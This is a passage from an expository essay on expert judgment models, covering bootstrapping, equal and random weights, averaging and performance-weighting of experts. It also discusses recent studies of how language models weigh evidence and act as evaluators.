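| All settings | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Novices | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
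| Experts | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Goldberg's 29 clinicians | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

For the experts in the meta-analysis, perfect control would add 0.02 to accuracy and perfect knowledge would add 0.20. Perfect control would add so little partly because experts who kept strictly to a linear rule would no longer make the valid departures from it that C measures. Similarly, Goldberg's clinicians lost about four times as much accuracy to a wrong rule as to inconsistency.

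Experts' rules matched the task less well than novices' rules did (an average G of 0.68 versus 0.83), but this does not show that experience makes rules worse. Karelaia and Hogarth found that G averaged 0.71 in tasks with more than three cues and 0.88 in tasks with fewer. All the field studies, but only about a quarter of the laboratory studies, used more than three cues. When Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for predictability and C, experts and novices did not differ significantly in G or in achievement. Experts did apply their rules more consistently, as shown by their higher R_s.

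Small samples may make the experts' rules look worse than they are. In about a quarter of the settings, each person made 25 judgments or fewer. With so few cases, chance distorts the weights in both equations, which tends to lower G. It also tends to raise R_s, because a regression partly fits chance variation in the judgments used to build it. Together, these distortions make knowledge look worse and control look better. R_e can be inflated in the same way. When Laubrock used 34 properties of 300 German chat messages to predict whether a person or an AI had written them, R_e was 0.56 on the messages used to fit the equation but 0.40 on messages left out.

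### Consistent judges who look inconsistent

The main objection to reading R_s as a measure of control is that a judge who consistently applies a nonlinear rule, or who uses an unrecorded cue, may look inconsistent while judging sensibly. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data on tasks with more than three cues, R_s averaged 0.75 when people had to work out the cues for themselves and 0.83 when researchers supplied them. Yet the first group was much more accurate, with an average achievement of 0.62 compared with 0.46. They had better rules, but they may also have noticed useful information that the researchers left out of the equations.

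Hoffman used repeated judgments to show how much of the variation that a linear model leaves unexplained is inconsistency. The model explains a share of the variance in the judgments equal to R_s squared, so an R_s of 0.80 leaves 36% unexplained. The judge then rates the same cases again, mixed in with others so that they are hard to recognise. If the ratings vary randomly between rounds, the correlation between the two rounds estimates how much of the variance is repeatable. The rest is inconsistency, while any repeatable variance that does not fit the linear model comes from a nonlinear rule or an unrecorded cue.

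If the correlation between rounds is 0.64, all of the unexplained 36% is inconsistency. If it is 0.90, only 10% is inconsistency, and the other 26% is a consistent part of how the person judges. For Hoffman's second judge of intelligence, the unexplained variance was split about evenly between inconsistency and this consistent part.

This difference affects the earlier estimate that inconsistency lowers achievement by 0.11. Removing only the random part of the judgments raises achievement to r_a divided by the square root of the correlation between rounds. If that correlation is 0.90, achievement rises by only 0.03, from 0.53 to 0.56. The linear model would still reach 0.64, but most of its advantage would come from discarding a consistent nonlinear pattern, or the use of an unrecorded cue, that added little accuracy. That is a fault in the judge's rule, but G does not measure it because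 G compares only the linear parts. The equation can therefore count errors in the rule as poor control.

Researchers can't distinguish a nonlinear rule from an unrecorded cue using repeated judgments alone. If the judge's departures from a linear rule repeat, but even a flexible equation based on the recorded cues can't predict them, the judge is probably using other information. This test works only if that information is available both times the judge sees the case.

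Comparing the two rounds can also overstate the judge's consistency if the judge remembers the first answers, or understate it if the judge learns something in between.

True inconsistency can have more than one source. Hall and Oppenheimer describe a 1994 framework by Stewart and Lusk that separates how reliably a person acquires information from how reliably they process it. A radiologist might see a shadow on a scan one day and miss it the next, or see it both times but weight it differently. A regression can fix the inconsistent weighting, but not the inconsistent reading if the radiologist still has to supply the cues.

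### Language models that identify a cue but give it no weight

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) found a similar gap between knowledge and its use in language models. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, they gave 13 models invented scenarios in which two sources disagreed. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which of the two claims it supported. They then swapped the records and asked again.

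Most of the stronger models identified the better source almost every time, but swapping the records changed their choices by very different amounts. GPT-6 Sol identified the better source in every case, and the swap moved its choices by 100 percentage points, a complete reversal. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, yet the swap had no effect on its choices. For Claude Opus 4.7, the effect was 33 points. Failure to identify the better source does not explain the weak effects. For Qwen3.5-27B, the effect was 0.7 points both in all the scenarios and in only those where the model had identified the better source both times.

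This resembles a failure of control because the model can state the relevant knowledge when asked but does not use it in its judgment. Reminders at the time of the decision can also help. When Zhang and colleagues restated the facts for Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of swapping the records rose from 1 point to 26. Organising the same facts by source made almost no further difference, but adding an explicit rule for weighing the evidence raised the effect to 64 points. Qwen3.6-27B also responded strongly to the added rule, while the smaller Qwen3.5-9B still did not use the records.

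A judge with poor control gives a cue too much weight in one case and too little in another. Qwen3.8-27B instead consistently gave the sources' track records no weight. That behaviour would look like a stable rule in an equation fitted to the model's choices, and its R_s could be high. If the track records ought to matter, the fault would appear in G, but the experiment cannot measure G because the unresolved disputes have no correct answer. When a trusted record settled the dispute, the models that had ignored the sources' track records answered almost perfectly.

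Sensitivity to irrelevant wording is closer to what Hammond and Summers meant by poor control. In the same experiment, changing the order of reports in the text shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points, although the timing of the events stayed the same. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested AI evaluators on Korean customer-support conversations, using scoring instructions that expressed the same rules in different ways. Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed its verdict on 7.9% of items when the instructions were in English instead of Korean. Some evaluators also changed their verdicts when a rule was phrased negatively, in at least one case reading the evidence correctly but applying the rule backwards. Each exact wording may produce the same answer every time, but an analyst who did not record the wording would see the shifts as inconsistency, just as an analyst can mistake a human judge's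 use of an unrecorded cue for carelessness.

Sometimes a model gives a factor little weight because its preferences differ from those of the people scoring it. *DistressBench* (2026) examined how language models reply to people in crisis. Most of the credit the models lost was for requirements they could apply correctly when told about them but did not favour when choosing between finished replies. When asked why they had left out practical resources, models explicitly defended the omission 39% of the time. These explanations may not reveal what produced the original replies, but the pattern looks more like a different set of weights than a lapse in applying the right ones.

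The chat messages in Laubrock's experiment show how much a stable but wrong rule can reduce accuracy. Four of the models, tested after an intermediate or final stage of training, had G values between −0.49 and −0.61. They tended to treat features such as long words and adjectives as signs of AI authorship, although the human messages contained more of them. When G is negative, greater consistency lowers accuracy because the model applies a backwards rule more reliably.

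Laubrock then trained a version of OLMo 2 on 1,994 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news writing, mixed into ordinary training data. This greatly improved its judgments of other newspaper articles. Its score rose to 2.18, compared with −0.06 for a version trained without the examples, on a scale where zero is chance and a negative score means the model tends to rank texts the wrong way round. On the chat messages, however, the same training lowered the score from 0.04 to −0.58, because the features that distinguish AI from human writing in the news do not distinguish them in chats. Classifiers applied to the model's internal states could still separate the human and AI chats about as well as before.

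## Does it matter whose weights are copied?

When favorable cues tend to occur together, it matters little whose weights an AI system copies, because almost any sensible weights rank the cases in much the same order. But the weights can determine the ranking if the cues trade off against each other. Robyn Dawes, who named judgmental bootstrapping, discovered the first of these facts partly by accident.

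In 1971 Dawes gave the usual explanation for why bootstrapping works, which is that it removes inconsistency from an expert's valid rule. If so, weights captured from an expert should predict better than random weights. Dawes thought the question too absurd to check until a research assistant had some spare time. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) describes the test. The assistant reversed cues where necessary so that a higher score always pointed to a higher value of the criterion, then drew each cue's weight at random from a normal distribution and removed any minus sign. Across 10,000 such models for each data set, random weights predicted about as well on average as weights captured from experts. Equal weights did better still, and Dawes wrote that his earlier explanation had been wrong.

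*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) defines an improper linear model as a weighted sum whose weights are not fitted to the outcome being predicted. The weights can be random, equal or fitted to a judge's predictions. The paper compares these three kinds in five studies that Dawes and Bernard Corrigan assembled in 1974.

| Study | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases | Best weights |
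|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Graduate grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Worth of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

All the figures are correlations with the criterion. Those for judges, their models and random weights are averages. The equal-weights model puts every cue on the same scale and adds them up. "Regression on new cases" fits weights to the outcomes of some people and tests them on others, so it shows the accuracy an analyst with outcome records could expect. "Best weights" are fitted and tested on the same people, so they give the highest correlation any weighted sum could have achieved on those data.

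The two rows on graduate grades cover the same 90 Illinois students, so only the columns for judges and their models differ. In the Oregon row, the judge is an admissions committee, and its 0.19 is based on only 23 students. The ellipses are a weak test of equal weights because the experimenters' formula for worth treated the three dimensions identically.

Models of judges did better than random weights in two rows and worse in three. Equal weights did better than the models of judges in every row. Equal weights must also do better than the average random model. Averaging the predictions of many random models cancels the differences in their weights, which leaves equal weights, and an average of valid predictors correlates more highly with the criterion than the individual predictors do on average.

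In the three graduate-school rows, equal weights even predicted new cases better than a regression did. Dawes argues that a regression needs about 15 or 20 cases per cue to beat equal weights, and the study of grades had only nine per cue. The clinical study had 78 patients per cue, and its regression predicted much better than equal weights, at 0.46 against 0.34.

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, ran a similar test on three samples totalling 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists had combined ratings on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, into an overall rating of each candidate. The overall ratings correlated 0.17, 0.16 and 0.13 with supervisors' ratings of job performance. Combining the seven ratings with random positive weights instead gave average correlations of 0.18, 0.34 and 0.24. The random weights predicted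 performance better than the psychologists' ratings in 77% of 10,000 runs in the first sample and in every run in the other two.

Yu and Kuncel then drew fresh random weights for every candidate, which lowered the averages to 0.09, 0.16 and 0.12. In two of the samples, the psychologists had done about as well as these randomly changing weights. But each sample pooled ratings from 23 to 30 psychologists, so some of the apparent inconsistency may be disagreement between them.

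### Why different weights give similar predictions

Suppose two experts each use a weighted sum of the same standardized cues. One expert's weights are a₁, a₂ and so on, the other's are b₁, b₂ and so on, and r_ij is the correlation between cues i and j (1 when i and j are the same cue). The correlation between their predictions is:

ΣΣ a_i b_j r_ij / √(ΣΣ a_i a_j r_ij × ΣΣ b_i b_j r_ij)

The top line pairs every weight of one expert with every weight of the other. If people with high test scores also tend to have high grades, an expert who relies on test scores and another who relies on grades will still favour many of the same people.

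The formula is simpler if every pair of cues has the same correlation, r, and each expert's weights add up to 1:

[(1 − r) Σab + r] / √{[(1 − r) Σa² + r] × [(1 − r) Σb² + r]}

Suppose two experts rank three cues in opposite orders of importance, one with weights a = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the other with weights b = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Then Σab = 0.06 + 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.21, and Σa² = Σb² = 0.46. If the correlation between each pair of cues is r = 0.4, the correlation between the two experts' predictions is (0.6 × 0.21 + 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.46 + 0.4) ≈ 0.78.

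| Correlation between cues | Correlation between the two experts | Pairs of cases they order differently | Correlation of equal weights with either expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 14% | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 22% | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.46 | 35% | 0.85 |
| −0.3 | −0.09 | 53% | 0.67 |

The percentages assume normally distributed cues. When cues are positively correlated, two experts who disagree completely about which cue matters most still agree about most pairs of cases. If one of them has the best possible weights, copying the other loses 22% of the achievable correlation with the criterion when r is 0.4 and 9% when r is 0.7. Equal weights lose only 6% and 2%. Real experts usually differ less than these two do.

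Adding cues makes the weights matter even less. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, cites a 1938 proof by Samuel Wilks that, with enough positively correlated cues, virtually any weighted sum gives the same predictions. In the formula, Σab and Σa² shrink as the weights spread over more cues, so the correlation approaches r divided by r, which is 1. If the example had 12 cues instead of three, with weights in the same proportions, the correlation at an r of 0.4 would rise from 0.78 to 0.92.

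The knowledge score (G) measures how closely a judge's model matches the best one. An expert who had the cues' importance exactly backwards could still have a G of 0.78, close to the average of 0.81 in Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) point out in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* that a high G may show only that judges weight the cues in the right directions.

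### When the cues trade off

At an r of −0.3, the same two experts disagree about slightly more than half of all pairs. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argues that people choosing between options usually face negatively correlated cues. They can easily reject a car that is both worse and more expensive than another. Once such cars are gone, any remaining car that is better than another in one way is worse in some other way, so the cues correlate negatively even if they correlated positively in the full set.

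In graduate admissions, test scores and grades go together among applicants in general, and Dawes and colleagues report that a simple formula could have screened out 55% of the applicants an Oregon committee went on to reject, without losing anyone the committee accepted. The hard cases are applicants with high scores and poor grades, or the reverse, so two experts whose models agree closely over the whole pool can disagree about most of the shortlist.

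In one of McClelland's examples, the options lie along a quarter circle. The option that is best on one quality scores 1 on it and 0 on the other, and the middle option scores 0.71 on both. The two qualities correlate −0.93. For someone who weights them 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights explain only about 12% of the variation in how good the options are. But equal weights select the middle option, which still gives this person 90% of the value of the best one. A system that copied an expert with the opposite priorities might reverse the weights, and its choice would then give this person only 60% of the best option's value.

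Even small negative correlations can also matter a lot when there are many cues. Eight cues can't all correlate with one another below −0.14, but with an average correlation of −0.11, scores from equal weights can share as little as 3% of their variance with scores from another set of weights. Rough weights can still work if they put the cues in the right order of importance. McClelland cites a comparison of 24 cars on 11 attributes, using weights set by a Californian automobile club. Equal weights led to a car worth 13% less than the best one by the club's standards, but weights based only on the attributes' order of importance led to the best car.

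Trade-offs may also help explain why equal weights did so much worse than regression in the clinical data. Dawes notes that patients are more likely to be psychotic if they score high on the schizophrenia and paranoia scales and low on depression. If severely ill patients tend to score high on all three, the reversed depression scale correlates negatively with the other two.

### What the expert contributes

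Even the random models used expert knowledge, because somebody had chosen the cues and knew whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that the skill lies in choosing the right variables, and that adding them up is then enough. Dawes illustrates this with a study by Hillel Einhorn in which pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The pathologists scored nine features of each biopsy and rated overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a regression on their feature scores did, modestly. This means the pathologists had recorded useful information but failed to combine it into a predictive rating.

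So when good signs occur together, a developer should worry less about whose weights to copy than about who chooses and scores the cues. Language models have begun to do some of this work. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) uses them to build medical checklists in which every item counts equally, and doctors can use the finished checklists without a language model.

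Many AI evaluators also work from a written list of criteria, and here the weights often do matter. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 AI evaluators compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. After leaving out two evaluators that were heavily influenced by the order of the responses, they found that evaluators with different overall preferences still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons but had different captured weights. Refitting only the weights to reference labels, which came from people, other AI systems or benchmarks, raised average agreement with those labels on new pairs from 66.5% to 72.0%. The gain fell to 4 points without one dataset that had unusually clear differences in style. The weights probably mattered because two decent answers to the same question often involve a trade-off, with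 one fuller and the other shorter.

Equal weights can also fail because of how the criteria are written. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response that gets the capital of France wrong but outscores a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. If three criteria describe the same quality, that quality gets triple weight. Yang and colleagues asked a language model which criterion in each pair mattered more, and weights based on its answers consistently outperformed equal weights on six benchmarks.

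Equal weights also don't give criteria equal influence unless the scores are on comparable scales, which is why Dawes standardized the cues. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that an AI evaluator's scores separated good from bad responses much more widely on some criteria than on others. But rescaling the scores to equalize these gaps reduced the share of groups ranked entirely correctly from 75% to 70% on one dataset, partly because stretching a small gap also magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores.

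### Models that read raw text or images

A model trained directly on an expert's scores for essays or scans is not given a list of cues. It has to learn from the scores what to look for, whether each feature is good or bad, and how much it counts. Nobody has defined the signs of the weights, so there is no equivalent of using random weights with the right signs. The choice of expert can therefore matter even where favorable cues tend to occur together, because the model may also copy what the expert overlooks or misreads. Dawes and colleagues concede that it is not always clear where coding the cues ends and combining them begins.

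Whether a cue counts for or against an option is also less stable in raw text than in test scores. Cao and colleagues used one dataset in which the wordier response tended to be preferred and another in which it tended to be rejected. Wainer advises discarding any cue whose direction is unknown, but a model trained on raw text may use it anyway. Language models in Laubrock's experiment got the direction wrong when they treated typically human features as signs of AI authorship.

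A developer can recreate much of Dawes's setting by having a language model score named attributes and then fitting weights to those scores. Cao and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning, or further training, the evaluator itself. With 256 labelled pairs from each dataset, fitting the weights worked better for all four evaluators tested. But with all the training data, fine-tuning worked better for three of the four, perhaps because it could learn attributes or combinations that the weighted sum left out.

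Models that make similar predictions on familiar cases may not do so elsewhere. In their review *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) note that models with nearly identical accuracy on their training data can perform very differently in a new environment. The formula for two experts shows one way this can happen. If the cues correlate 0.7 in the hospital that supplied the training data and −0.3 among patients another hospital refers for a second opinion, the same models of the two experts will go from near agreement to none. A developer can check for this without outcome data by running models of several experts on the cases the system will face and comparing their predictions, looking separately at the close cases.

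## Does averaging experts beat modelling one of them?

In Goldberg's data, the average of the clinicians' ratings predicted better than the model of a typical clinician. A few clinicians did better than the average, but nobody could have picked them out without knowing the diagnoses. These are the correlations with the diagnoses across all 861 patients:

| Source of the prediction | Validity |
|---|---|
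| Most accurate model of a clinician | 0.43 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Composite judge (average of all 29) | 0.35 |
| Model of the composite judge | 0.33 |
| Typical model of a clinician | 0.31 |
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |

Averaging the clinicians' judgments gained 0.07 over the typical clinician, and modelling a single clinician gained 0.03. Doing both gained 0.05, less than averaging alone. The averaged judgments also beat the typical model at six of the seven clinics.

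### Why modelling did not improve the average

For the composite judge, G is 0.72, R_e is 0.46, 1 − R_s is 0.11 and C is 0.13. With these values, Goldberg's condition gives a gain of 0.72 × 0.46 × 0.11 = 0.036 from discarding inconsistency and a loss of 0.13 × 0.89 × 0.45 = 0.052 from discarding valid knowledge. The model should therefore do worse than the composite judge by 0.016, and Goldberg reports a difference of 0.017.

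For the typical clinician, the gain was 0.072 and the loss 0.046. Averaging halves the gain because one clinician's careless high rating tends to cancel another's careless low one, leaving less inconsistency for a model to remove. But averaging does not cancel a nonlinear pattern that many of the clinicians recognise, and the linear model leaves that pattern out. The pattern is clearer with less noise, which is why C rises from 0.08 to 0.13.

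The result held on new patients. The composite judge beat its model by 0.02 whether Goldberg built the model from all 861 patients or from only 86. Averaging a smaller panel would leave more inconsistency, and Goldberg thought modelling might then help.

As in the invented eight-patient example, the weights in the composite's model are the averages of the individual clinicians' weights. This follows from least squares, which computes a judge's weights as

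b = (X′X)⁻¹X′y

where y is the list of the judge's ratings and X is the table of cues. If every judge rates the same patients, X is the same for all of them, and the weights are just fixed sums of the ratings. The average of the 29 sets of weights is therefore (X′X)⁻¹X′ multiplied by the average ratings, which is the model of the composite judge. If the judges rate different patients, averaging their models gives only approximately the same answer as fitting one model to all the ratings.

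### How much averaging can add

A short formula gives the validity of an average. Suppose n judges have a mean validity of r, their judgments correlate ρ with one another on average, and the analyst standardizes each judge's ratings before adding them up. The sum has a covariance of nr with the standardized criterion and a variance of n + n(n − 1)ρ. Dividing the first by the square root of the second gives the validity of the sum, which is also the validity of the average:

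r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, credit this result to Robin Hogarth, who published it in 1978. As n grows, the validity approaches r/√ρ but never exceeds it.

The formula suits Goldberg's data well because the clinicians all had to spread their ratings over the scale in the same way. With r at 0.28 and the average of 29 at 0.35, ρ must be about 0.63. The ceiling is then 0.28/√0.63, or about 0.35, which the 29 clinicians had practically reached.

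| Clinicians averaged | Expected validity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 29 | 0.35 |
| Any larger number | 0.35 |

The typical model of one clinician (0.31) was about as accurate as the average of two clinicians' judgments. Averaging three clinicians' judgments would have been enough to beat it.

Shared errors limit how accurate the average can be. Each rating has a part the clinicians share and a part peculiar to the individual, and averaging removes only the individual part. If the clinicians had shared only some insight into the diagnosis, their ratings would have correlated only about 0.28 × 0.28, or 0.08, and a large enough panel would have been almost perfectly accurate. The remaining 0.55 of their actual correlation comes from shared influences unrelated to the diagnosis, such as giving too much weight to the same scale, so a thirtieth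 clinician would make most of the same mistakes.

A panel of n experts is as useful as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) fully independent experts, according to Broomell and Budescu. Goldberg's 29 clinicians are therefore as useful as 1.6 independent ones.

The same figures support the explanation of why the model of the composite did worse. With a ρ of 0.63, only about 2% of the variance in the average of 29 ratings is peculiar to individual clinicians. The linear model leaves 21% of the total variance in that average unexplained, so nearly all of what it misses must be something the clinicians shared.

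Experts tend to agree because they see the same cues, have similar training and may weight the cues similarly. In Broomell and Budescu's mathematical model, agreement usually depends most on how strongly the cues correlate. They tested the model on 16 keen fantasy baseball players, who estimated the worth of real players from a few statistics. When the statistics correlated 0.27 on average, the participants' estimates correlated 0.61 with one another. With a different set of statistics that correlated 0.74, the estimates correlated 0.88. So when cues correlate strongly, it matters little which expert's weights a system copies, and averaging several experts adds little.

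In the studies that Broomell and Budescu cite, correlations between experts were 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. If the correlation is 0.8, averaging even an unlimited number of experts can raise validity by only 12% over a single expert's.

Adding someone who is less accurate but makes different mistakes can therefore help. Suppose a panel has two clinicians like Goldberg's. Adding a third of the same kind gives the panel's average a validity of 0.32. Adding someone with a validity of only 0.22, but whose judgments correlate 0.3 with those of each of the other two, gives 0.33. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) shows that the ideal panel has members whose judgments correlate negatively, so that some do well when others do badly.

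### Finding the best expert

A single expert beats even an unlimited panel if that expert's validity is above the panel's ceiling. Four of Goldberg's 29 clinicians were more accurate than the composite judge, and so were about ten of the 29 models. Using one of those models would also have taken much less work, because the composite requires every clinician to rate every patient.

It is hard to know which clinician to model. Goldberg tested two possible signs of a good judge that do not depend on the diagnoses. The clinicians' consistency, R_s, was unrelated to their accuracy. Agreement with the composite judge was a little more useful. Models of clinicians who agreed closely with the composite were about as accurate as it was, while models of those who agreed less were either much better or much worse. Agreement can therefore identify a safe choice but not the best one. Goldberg recommended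 modelling either the composite judge or the clinician closest to it if the clinicians' time is scarce, and using their averaged ratings if time is plentiful or a small gain in accuracy is very important.

In *Wisdom or Madness* (2025), Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert forecasts, analysed 40 panels of experts who had given ranges for quantities with known answers. In panels that were accurate overall, the experts who agreed most with their colleagues about which ranges contained the truth tended to be the most accurate, but in inaccurate panels they tended to be the least accurate. This helps explain why agreement is an uncertain guide to accuracy, since someone without the answers doesn't know which kind of panel they have.

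Logic alone also reveals little about which expert is right. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) notes that two experts who disagree can't both be entirely right, whereas complete agreement doesn't rule out any level of accuracy. In one example, two graders compared 25 pairs of AI responses, choosing the first, the second or a tie. One called ten pairs ties and the other only three. From counts like these alone, Corrada-Emmanuel could prove that at least one grader was right on less than half of the pairs in some category, but not which grader.

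Reputation is also a poor substitute for outcomes when judging how well experts forecast. Cooke reports in *Resources* that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status.

If outcomes are available, it may be better to fit a model to them directly than to use them to pick the best judge. A regression on Goldberg's diagnoses reached 0.46, and a simple formula that added three of the scales and subtracted two reached 0.44. Both were more accurate than the best model of any clinician. Using outcomes to choose a judge is most useful when there are too few to estimate 11 weights, but then there may also be too few to tell which judge is best. The most accurate clinician at one of Goldberg's clinics was not the most accurate at the others.

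Davis-Stober and colleagues conclude that a weighted average is almost always better than trying to pick the best person, unless the pick is certain to be right. Suppose an analyst has a 70% chance of choosing expert A and a 30% chance of choosing expert B. Weighting A's estimate by 0.7 and B's by 0.3 always gives an expected squared error at least as low as choosing between them with those probabilities, because squaring makes one large error count for more than two errors half its size. The argument doesn't show that equal weights beat a well-informed choice, and in Goldberg's data they would not have.

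### Small groups of good forecasters

An analyst who has some record of the experts' past accuracy can also average just the best few. Soll (2013) describes averaging the top five as a compromise between following one expert and averaging everyone. Following one expert can work well if experts differ greatly in skill and the chosen one is among the better ones, but Soll notes that people tend to do it too often and so lose the benefits of averaging.

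Jack Soll and two colleagues tested the compromise on a long-running American survey of professional economic forecasters, and Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* summarises the results. When the researchers added forecasters in random order, larger groups were always more accurate. When they ranked forecasters by their accuracy over the previous five quarters, the average of the top ten was more accurate than the average of everyone, and adding more people made it worse. In the formula, each lower-ranked forecaster reduces r, and after the first ten, averaging has little individual error left to remove.

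In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri found the same among about 2.5 million participants in fantasy football, in which people choose real players and score points based on how those players perform. Participants' number of past seasons and average ranking in them explained 23% of the variation in their scores the following season, so the game involves some skill and a lot of luck. Small groups chosen in advance using such records made better choices than the whole crowd. Many participants would also have scored more by copying one person who had done well in the past.

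Football and economic forecasting are good settings for selecting experts by their track record, because the results are frequent and clear. Clinicians who rarely learn what happened to their patients don't build up such a record.

Groups usually vote instead of averaging when a question has only a few possible answers, such as which candidate will win an election. The Santa Fe Institute reports research by Mirta Galesic and colleagues in which groups of five to seven randomly chosen people were likely to outperform larger ones on such questions. One reason this can happen is that when most people are wrong about a hard question, a larger group is more likely to choose the wrong answer.

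### Weighting experts by past performance

An analyst can give weaker experts less weight instead of excluding them. Suppose two experts make independent, unbiased estimates. The first has an average squared error of 1 and the second has an average squared error of 4, so the second's errors are typically twice as large.

| Weight on the better expert | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0.35 (ranking reversed) | 1.81 |
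| 0.50 (equal weights) | 1.25 |
| 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 0.80 (best possible) | 0.80 |
| 1.00 (better expert alone) | 1.00 |

Equal weights do worse here than using only the better expert, but giving the better expert moderately more weight does better than either. Martini and Sprenger (2015), in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, describe theorems that generalise this example. If every expert's weight lies between an equal share and the best possible weight, the weighted average always beats the equal one, so the analyst does not need to know exactly how good each expert is. The result also holds under some kinds of bias and correlation between the experts. But ranking the experts in the wrong order, as in the first row, hurts accuracy.

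The best-known method of this kind is Cooke's classical model, which governments have used to assess nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and food-borne disease. The experts answer the questions of interest, plus about ten or more calibration questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, middle and high estimate, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low estimate and a 5% chance that it is above the high one.

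The method then scores each expert in two ways. Statistical accuracy measures whether the expert's ranges contain the true answers about as often as they should. An expert whose 90% ranges miss half the answers gets a low score. Informativeness rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can include the truth by giving a very wide range. An expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores, and the review *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) notes that experts who perform badly enough get no weight.

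Early evidence for performance weights had a serious weakness. They scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 sets of expert judgments, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the scores came from the same formula and calibration questions used to set the weights. This comparison naturally favours performance weights, because they were chosen to maximise that score.

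Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, answer the second part of this criticism. They used 49 later studies with 530 experts, set the weights with about 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. But the measure was still the product of the method's own two scores, statistical accuracy and informativeness, and the advantage came from informativeness. On statistical accuracy alone, performance weights averaged 0.43 and equal weights 0.54, where a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5.

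The advantage of performance weights over equal weights depended mainly on how good the best expert was. In studies where that expert had a statistical accuracy above 0.5, performance weights scored about 2.1 times as high as equal weights, compared with only 1.2 times in the others. The advantage was also larger in studies where the method gave all the weight to one expert. Performance weighting is therefore partly a way of finding the best expert.

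A second criticism is that a few calibration questions can't reliably distinguish good experts from lucky ones. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues think past performance can be a useful guide, but they describe the debate as heated and report that opponents consider stable differences between experts too difficult to measure.

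To test whether the differences were luck, Cooke and colleagues randomly exchanged answers among the members of each panel. If the experts were equally good, the shuffled panels should have looked like the real ones. But the members of the real panels differed far more in quality than chance could explain. This is strong evidence that some experts were better than others within a single set of questions on one subject. It does not show that ten questions are enough to rank a particular panel's members correctly, or that the ranking would hold in another field or ten years later.

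How the analyst combines the answers can matter more than the weights. In one of the studies, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of their middle estimates was 533, because a few very high guesses pulled it up. Cooke and colleagues instead averaged the experts' whole probability distributions and took the middle of the result, which was close to 200 with either equal or performance weights. Over 570 such questions, averaging the middle estimates typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as pooling the distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as pooling them with performance weights. Most of the improvement thus came from asking for ranges and pooling them properly, rather than from the performance weights. This comparison also appears to have reused the questions used to set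 the weights.

Wild guesses also explain why Cooke judged averaging so much more harshly than Goldberg did. In the 40 panels Cooke analysed in 2025, the average of the experts' middle estimates was barely more accurate than a randomly chosen expert, and Cooke advised people to "look for better experts not bigger crowds". Some of those estimates were wrong by a factor of a million or more, and one such number can ruin an average. Goldberg's clinicians rated everyone on the same 11-step scale, so no single rating could move the average far.

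Performance weighting can also combine the answers of several AI systems. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) had language models assign probabilities to the possible answers to multiple-choice questions, and used a fifth of the questions in each subject to set the weights. A model gained weight for giving the right answer a high probability and lost a lot of weight for confident mistakes.

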